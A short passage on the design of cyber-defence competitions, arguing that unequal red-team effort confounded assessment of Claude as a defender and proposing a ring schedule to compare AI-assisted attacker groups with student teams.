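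Comparing defenders also requires the red team to try equally hard against each of them, which it didn't do in the 2025 qualifier. Claude's apparent strength therefore partly reflects being left alone, and its defensive skill can't be separated from that effect unless someone recorded how much time the red team spent on each network. Organisers could avoid this problem by giving every defender the same number of attack sessions of the same length, preferably without telling the red team which network Claude is defending. A second red team would show whether the defenders' ranking depends on who attacks, and a second network would show whether it depends on the setting.

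In the 2026 national final, AI agents helped the red team against students, but the groups of attackers were nested in the student teams, with each group attacking only its own team. A modest change to the schedule would separate the effects of groups and teams. Each group could spend one session attacking its own team and another attacking the next team's network, with the last group moving to the first team. This would link the groups and teams in a closed ring, so that each could be compared with all the others. The links would be weak because each group would have only two sessions, and the groups would have to keep their agents unchanged between sessions. Even so, publishing the results of each session would give researchers their first chance to fit the model to AI-assisted attackers and human defenders.
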